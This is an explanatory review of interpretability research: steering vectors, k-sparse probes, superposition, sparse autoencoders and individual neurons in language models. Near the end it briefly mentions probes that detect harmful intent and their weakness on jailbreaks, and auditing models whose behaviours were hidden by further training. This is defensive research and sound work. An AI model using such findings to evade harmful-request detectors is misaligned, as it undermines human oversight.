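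In the first experiment, he used gradient descent to find a single vector **v** and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding **v** at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. If intensity corresponded to scaling, a greater strength would have produced more of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task, so adding the vectors did not compose their tasks.

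These results bear more on how networks use activations than on whether probes can read them. When **v** is added at strength α, a linear probe **w** at that layer gives

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The probe's reading rises or falls steadily with α, while the model switches from one task to another. The switching must come from the layers after the one Hewitt edited, since the edit only moves the activation along a straight line. A network could form every concept linearly from ordinary text, so that linear probes read all of them well, and still respond to added vectors in this way. It is therefore risky to assume that moving along a good probe's direction will change only the concept it reads.

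A steering vector found by optimisation may be unnatural, pushing activations to places that no text would produce. The model's response would then be weak evidence about the features it normally uses. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider other steering vectors more natural. He argues that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better while keeping the text fluent. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define naturalness formally and show that the definition avoids his counterexamples.

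His reply is a fair challenge, but better steering isn't evidence that a direction is natural. The patching experiments on GPT-2 described earlier showed that searching for an effective direction can find a pathway the model doesn't normally use. One possible definition of a natural direction would include only differences between activations from real texts, at strengths that real texts produce. Hewitt's experiments leave open whether such vectors also switch tasks, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But the experiments do show that we can't infer how a model will respond to a direction at one strength from how it responds at another.

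Other work on steering supports his caution about treating an effective vector as the model's own representation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can affect behaviour in indistinguishable ways, so a vector that works need not be the one the model uses. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another.

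In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with the components found for the same concepts by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into parts. The matching component was among the top 20 in a steering vector at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This could mean that the steering vectors don't represent the concepts, or equally that the autoencoders' components don't.

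## Is a concept held in one neuron, in a direction or in a learned component?

In the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found one neuron whose value correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Their linear probe for the same dates used a weighted sum of 4,096 activation values. The model might hold dates in that neuron, or in a direction to which the neuron contributes only a little. Researchers also look for concepts in learned components, which they find by training another network to split activations into parts.

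A linear probe's score can't show whether a concept is held in one neuron, in a direction or in a learned component, because a single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of zero on every other neuron. Each possibility therefore needs its own test.

| Where the concept might be | Evidence that it is there | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | The neuron's value alone predicts the concept | Changing that value changes the output as expected |
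| A direction across many neurons | A weighted sum predicts the concept much better than any single neuron | Moving activations along the direction changes the output as expected |
| A learned component | A component that training found without labels matches the concept | Removing the component changes the output as expected |

In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of a layer's feed-forward network, or MLP, not an entry of the residual stream. The axes of the stream are arbitrary, as explained earlier, but those of the hidden layer are not, because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each hidden unit separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, so it is reasonable to look for concepts in individual hidden units.

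### Matching single units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched units in image-classification networks to concepts such as "dog" and "sky". They used images in which people had marked where each concept appears. A unit in these networks produces a map of values across the image. For each unit, they set a threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions, and compared the region above the threshold with the marked region:

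overlap = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the region where the unit exceeds its threshold, L is the region that shows the concept, and the sums run over all the images. A unit counted as a detector if its overlap exceeded 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, because if M and L each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8 of the 192 pixels they cover together, which gives an overlap of 0.042. But a much higher cut-off would exclude large concepts. If sky covers 10% of all pixels, a unit whose region covers 0.5% can't have an overlap above 0.05, even if its whole region is sky.

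They also rotated a layer's activations at random, and far fewer concepts then matched a single unit. An unpenalised linear probe would do equally well after the rotation, because rotation preserves all the information. This is good evidence that units line up with concepts better than arbitrary directions do, though carefully chosen directions may still do better than units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons.

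The best-known example from language is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They fitted a linear probe for sentiment with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and noticed that one of the network's 4,096 units had a very large weight. On a set of film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all the units. Fixing the unit at a high value while the network generated text made the reviews positive, and fixing it at a low value made them negative.

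The sentiment neuron predicts sentiment and the network uses it, but this doesn't show that sentiment is represented only in that neuron. The other 4,095 units might predict sentiment almost as well, and fitting a probe to those units alone would test this.

### Directions built from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started from directions instead of units. To represent "striped", they collected striped images and random images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The classifier's direction **v** is the concept activation vector. They then tested whether moving along it would make the network more confident that an image shows a zebra:

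S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for image x, and h computes the network's score for "zebra" from that activation. The gradient ∇h measures how the score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 90 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9.

A classifier trained to separate two sets of random images also produces a direction, which might get a high score by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many random sets and kept only the concepts whose scores differed reliably from chance. Unlike an ordinary probe, TCAV tests how the output responds. But it counts only the sign of the response, so a direction that barely affects the zebra score can get the same TCAV score of 0.9 as one that affects it strongly.

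In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with directions on the same concepts. For each concept, they found the best single filter (one unit's map across the image) and learned a weighted combination of filters. The combination usually did better, and individual filters contributed to several concepts. Some advantage was almost inevitable, because a combination can match any single filter by giving it all the weight. The size of the advantage and the number of filters needed are therefore more informative than the fact that the combination did better.

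### Limiting a probe to k neurons

A k-sparse probe can test both single neurons and combinations of neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that could give non-zero weights to at most k neurons in a layer, and varied k from 1 to 256.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average values differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated both steps until k neurons remained. For small k, they also used an algorithm that can find a provably best set of k neurons among those kept in the first step.

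They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P, the share of detections that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that the probe detects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The curve of F1 against k indicates how concentrated the information is. These invented scores show three possible patterns.

| Pattern | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron is enough | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
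| A few neurons are needed | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The information is spread widely | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Several neurons may carry a concept even if a probe's accuracy doesn't improve when it uses more than one. If ten neurons carry identical copies, a probe on any one of them scores the same as a probe on all ten. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss such redundant neurons, and suggest removing the neurons a probe finds and searching again.

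They also argue that a k-sparse probe is a more reliable sign of what the network represents and uses, because it has too little capacity to memorise. They are right about capacity when k is small, but a good score on any probe is not evidence that the network uses the information.

### French, Go code and "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. The clearest single neurons responded to the kind of text the model was processing, including one for French, one for US patent documents and one for the programming language Go. Many programming languages have the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code.

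Setting these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text of the relevant kind and hardly affected its predictions of other text. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. A neuron in a large model can therefore detect French very well even if the model barely depends on it.

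Compound words gave a very different result. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases, and did the same for 20 other compounds. For each one, they found many neurons that almost perfectly separated the compound from its component words in other phrases. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Such neurons are called polysemantic, as opposed to monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature.

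Adding up three of these neurons detected "social security" almost perfectly. Some invented activations show how this can work.

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| unrelated phrase A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| unrelated phrase B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| unrelated phrase C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some unrelated phrase than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron can isolate the compound. A threshold of 10 on the sum of the neurons' values isolates it, because the unrelated phrases activate different neurons.

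A concept can also need several neurons simply because it combines features that each have a dedicated neuron. A model might detect athletes with one neuron for footballers, another for tennis players and so on. Or it might detect living female footballers by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "football". In both cases a 1-sparse probe does badly and a k-sparse probe does well, as with "social security". Researchers can recognise the athlete case by checking whether only one of the neurons fires for each person. The footballer case is harder to tell apart from polysemantic neurons because all three neurons fire together.

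Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the number used for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. Some features may take more neurons in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might use one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model, although each would have a more specific meaning.

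### Three concepts in two dimensions

In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose an activation has two entries and the network represents three concepts along the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The table gives the reading along each direction.

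| Active concepts | Activation | A reading | B reading | C reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros and all three readings are correct. When A and B are both active, their readings are half their true strength, and when all three concepts are active, they cancel out. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.25 on the A reading would still detect A correctly except when all three are active.

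How much this interference matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of three concepts is active in a random 5% of inputs, two or more are active together in only 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is active half the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found the same trade-off in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often active, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others, but when features were rare, they stored more than two, with some interference.

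Superposition makes neurons polysemantic because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two are distinct. For example, if a network has two neurons and represents two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't show that a network has more concepts than neurons.

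### Components from a sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along overlapping directions, researchers can search for the directions themselves. A 2023 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists three strategies from earlier work on toy models: building networks without superposition, looking for a larger set of directions in ordinary networks, or combining the two.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model modified so that its MLPs keep only their strongest activations, and reports that the neurons are highly monosemantic. Because the meanings of those neurons are largely known, researchers can use the model to check whether other methods recover the right features.

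Sparse autoencoders follow the strategy of searching ordinary networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual encoder, which turns an activation **h** into a longer list of component strengths **f**. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one component. In the classic version, training minimises

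‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few components at a time. Training uses no labels, so researchers afterwards look at the text that activates each component most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

For the three concepts above, an autoencoder with one component per concept rebuilds any single concept exactly. With the biases set to zero, the pair A and B produces strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which rebuild only half of the activation. If the autoencoder has a spare component and A and B often occur together, training may point it along (0.5, 0.87) to represent the pair. The pair then needs only one component at strength 1, whereas representing A and B separately at full strength would double the penalty. The component for A would then have strength 0 on some inputs that contain A. Components therefore depend on the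 penalty, the number of components and the training text, and needn't match the concepts people would name.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Good components should make probing easier. An autoencoder can't add information about a concept to an activation, but it might concentrate the existing information in one or two components, so that a probe needs only a few labelled examples to find it.

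Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 datasets. They selected the components whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with logistic regression and other standard classifiers on the original activations. They did this in the ordinary setting and also with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and distribution shift, where they had most reason to expect an advantage.

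The autoencoder probes did best on some datasets. To test whether they would be a useful addition to a researcher's options, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset by validation score, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Including them gave no consistent improvement. This is a fairer test than counting wins, because with enough datasets even a poor method will do best on some of them.

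Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of prompts, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe on the single best component couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 components fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompts.

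The team then trained autoencoders on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. An ordinary linear probe fitted to the reconstructed activations **ĥ** also did worse on the new prompts than one fitted to the original activations. This suggests the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information, rather than only splitting it among too many components. The team gave this line of research a lower priority.

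Both studies concern concepts for which researchers already have labels. For such concepts, a plain probe is the sensible first choice because it takes fewer resources and is usually at least as accurate. The studies provide less evidence about how to find concepts that nobody thought to label. A probe for harmful intent won't reveal that a model also represents, say, whether the user is a child; researchers would have to test for that separately. A list of learned components can suggest concepts to test for, and researchers can then collect labels and train a probe to check whether the model represents them.

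Learned components can also reveal a flaw in a dataset. If the component that best predicts the label "written by an AI" responds to final full stops, the labels probably correlate with punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders could reveal such spurious correlations, but that simple methods without autoencoders could too.

A plausible description of a component doesn't by itself show what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Interpreting components therefore requires a random-weights baseline as much as training probes does.

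### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Part of their case is that earlier work had mostly looked at the inputs that activate a neuron and paid less attention to its effect. In many current language models, a neuron with the activation z adds a vector to the residual stream as follows:

z = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

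contribution = z **w**

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The vectors **g** and **u** determine when the neuron fires, and **w** determines what it writes. All three are fixed after training. A neuron may fire on thousands of unrelated inputs, but it always writes a positive or negative multiple of **w**. A probe on the neuron's activation tests when the neuron fires, so it can miss that the neuron has a simple effect on the output.

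*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron makes "John" more likely in text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates it doesn't mention John. A 1-sparse probe using this neuron would probably do badly at detecting religious text, but might do well at detecting whether the next word is "John".

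Researchers used the J-lens to translate neurons' outputs into words, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron's output represented two unrelated concepts at once. This is consistent with the finding that neurons fire on unrelated phrases, because those phrases may require the same output.

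Whether a neuron has one meaning also depends on what counts as one concept. The "John" neuron writes one word but is used for two different people, so it has one meaning if a concept is a word and two if a concept is a person. The lens can miss information whose effect on the output varies with the context, so it may also make a neuron look simpler than it is.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. On their account, the network spreads a fact across neurons that people can still interpret individually.

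### How few neurons does a behaviour need?

Arora and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the top k, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. They call the remaining set a circuit, and score it by

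faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the average difference in score between the right and wrong verbs. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with all the neurons averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else. A good circuit should leave almost no preference for the right verb when it is missing.

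About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching the circuits built from sparse-autoencoder components. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used entries of the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Each entry sums contributions from all the neurons and is no more special than any other direction in the output. Circuits made from these entries had to be about 100 times larger. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

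In another test, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state.

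This is strong evidence that some individual neurons have specific effects. It doesn't show that the circuit as a whole is easy to understand, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and set aside 234 others. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

People had also chosen the tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons without choosing a task in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million texts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which neurons most affected each prediction, and grouped the neurons that appeared together more often than they would by chance. They then tested each group on new texts by removing it, and by keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

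One group has six neurons in six layers and makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". The researchers removed all the other neurons in those layers, except a few that are active on nearly all text, and then removed members of the group. The table shows the resulting Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions, where 0 means no change.

| Members removed | Change in predictions |
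|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and one other, in layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who removed only that neuron might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

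Groups of at most 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The method may have found no small group for most texts because some behaviours need many neurons. It also can't find a group that works across several tokens, because it uses only the last token of each text, and it assigns each neuron to just one group at a time.

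### Silencing the weakest neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. At each token they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of a neuron's influence comes from its strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

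In one test, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's topic. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, random text will rarely mention any American state, so the description "American places" might work as well as "Colorado". Using passages about Utah instead would make the test harder and more informative.

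A further test used the description to predict the neuron's value at each token, then replaced the real activations with the predictions. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage from silencing the neuron. This test gives better evidence because a vague description would predict the wrong strengths at many tokens.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the companion essay to this work, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He argues that many apparently unrelated jobs are extensions of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose other uses often turned out to be predicting the word "boat". A tool that looked only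 at the preceding text had missed this.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. The "iy" neuron's history explains how it came to detect both "do it yourself" and other words with "iy", but a probe for "do it yourself" based on that neuron would still give false alarms on the other words. The essay, from October 2026, challenges the common view that neurons are polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) described neurons this way.

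The figure of 92.2% also depends on the model and on whether one counts the share or the number of neurons. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which leaves a researcher much more to explain.

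The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. That would fit a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them. This is still a small share, so the result is weaker but still holds.

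### Neurons as detectors, and on which text

If single neurons represent concepts well, they should make good detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for detecting harmful text based on what activates them and what they output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. This resembles the result for sparse autoencoders, and the reason may be similar. Training fits a classifier's direction to the labels, whereas a neuron's direction is fixed in advance.

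Neurons did better at changing behaviour, where adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. The auditor has no labels for this task because the behaviours are unknown.

All these results depend on the text researchers use. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, one neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the wider data. The rest were on section headings, which were so rare in the random comparison text that they hardly affected the score.

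In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to Goodfire's work on the grounds that descriptions of a network's internals that work on ordinary text may fail in unfamiliar situations. Those situations matter most because researchers study a network's internals partly to predict what it will do in them. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense text, jailbreaks, strange tokens known to confuse models, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

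The descriptions may hold on such text despite the objection, but the groups that Shilov and colleagues found were sensitive to the data used in the search, which suggests that it is worth checking. Jailbreaks would be an especially useful test for neurons that detect harmful requests, because people who write jailbreaks deliberately avoid the words and phrasing that a description of the neuron is likely to rely on.
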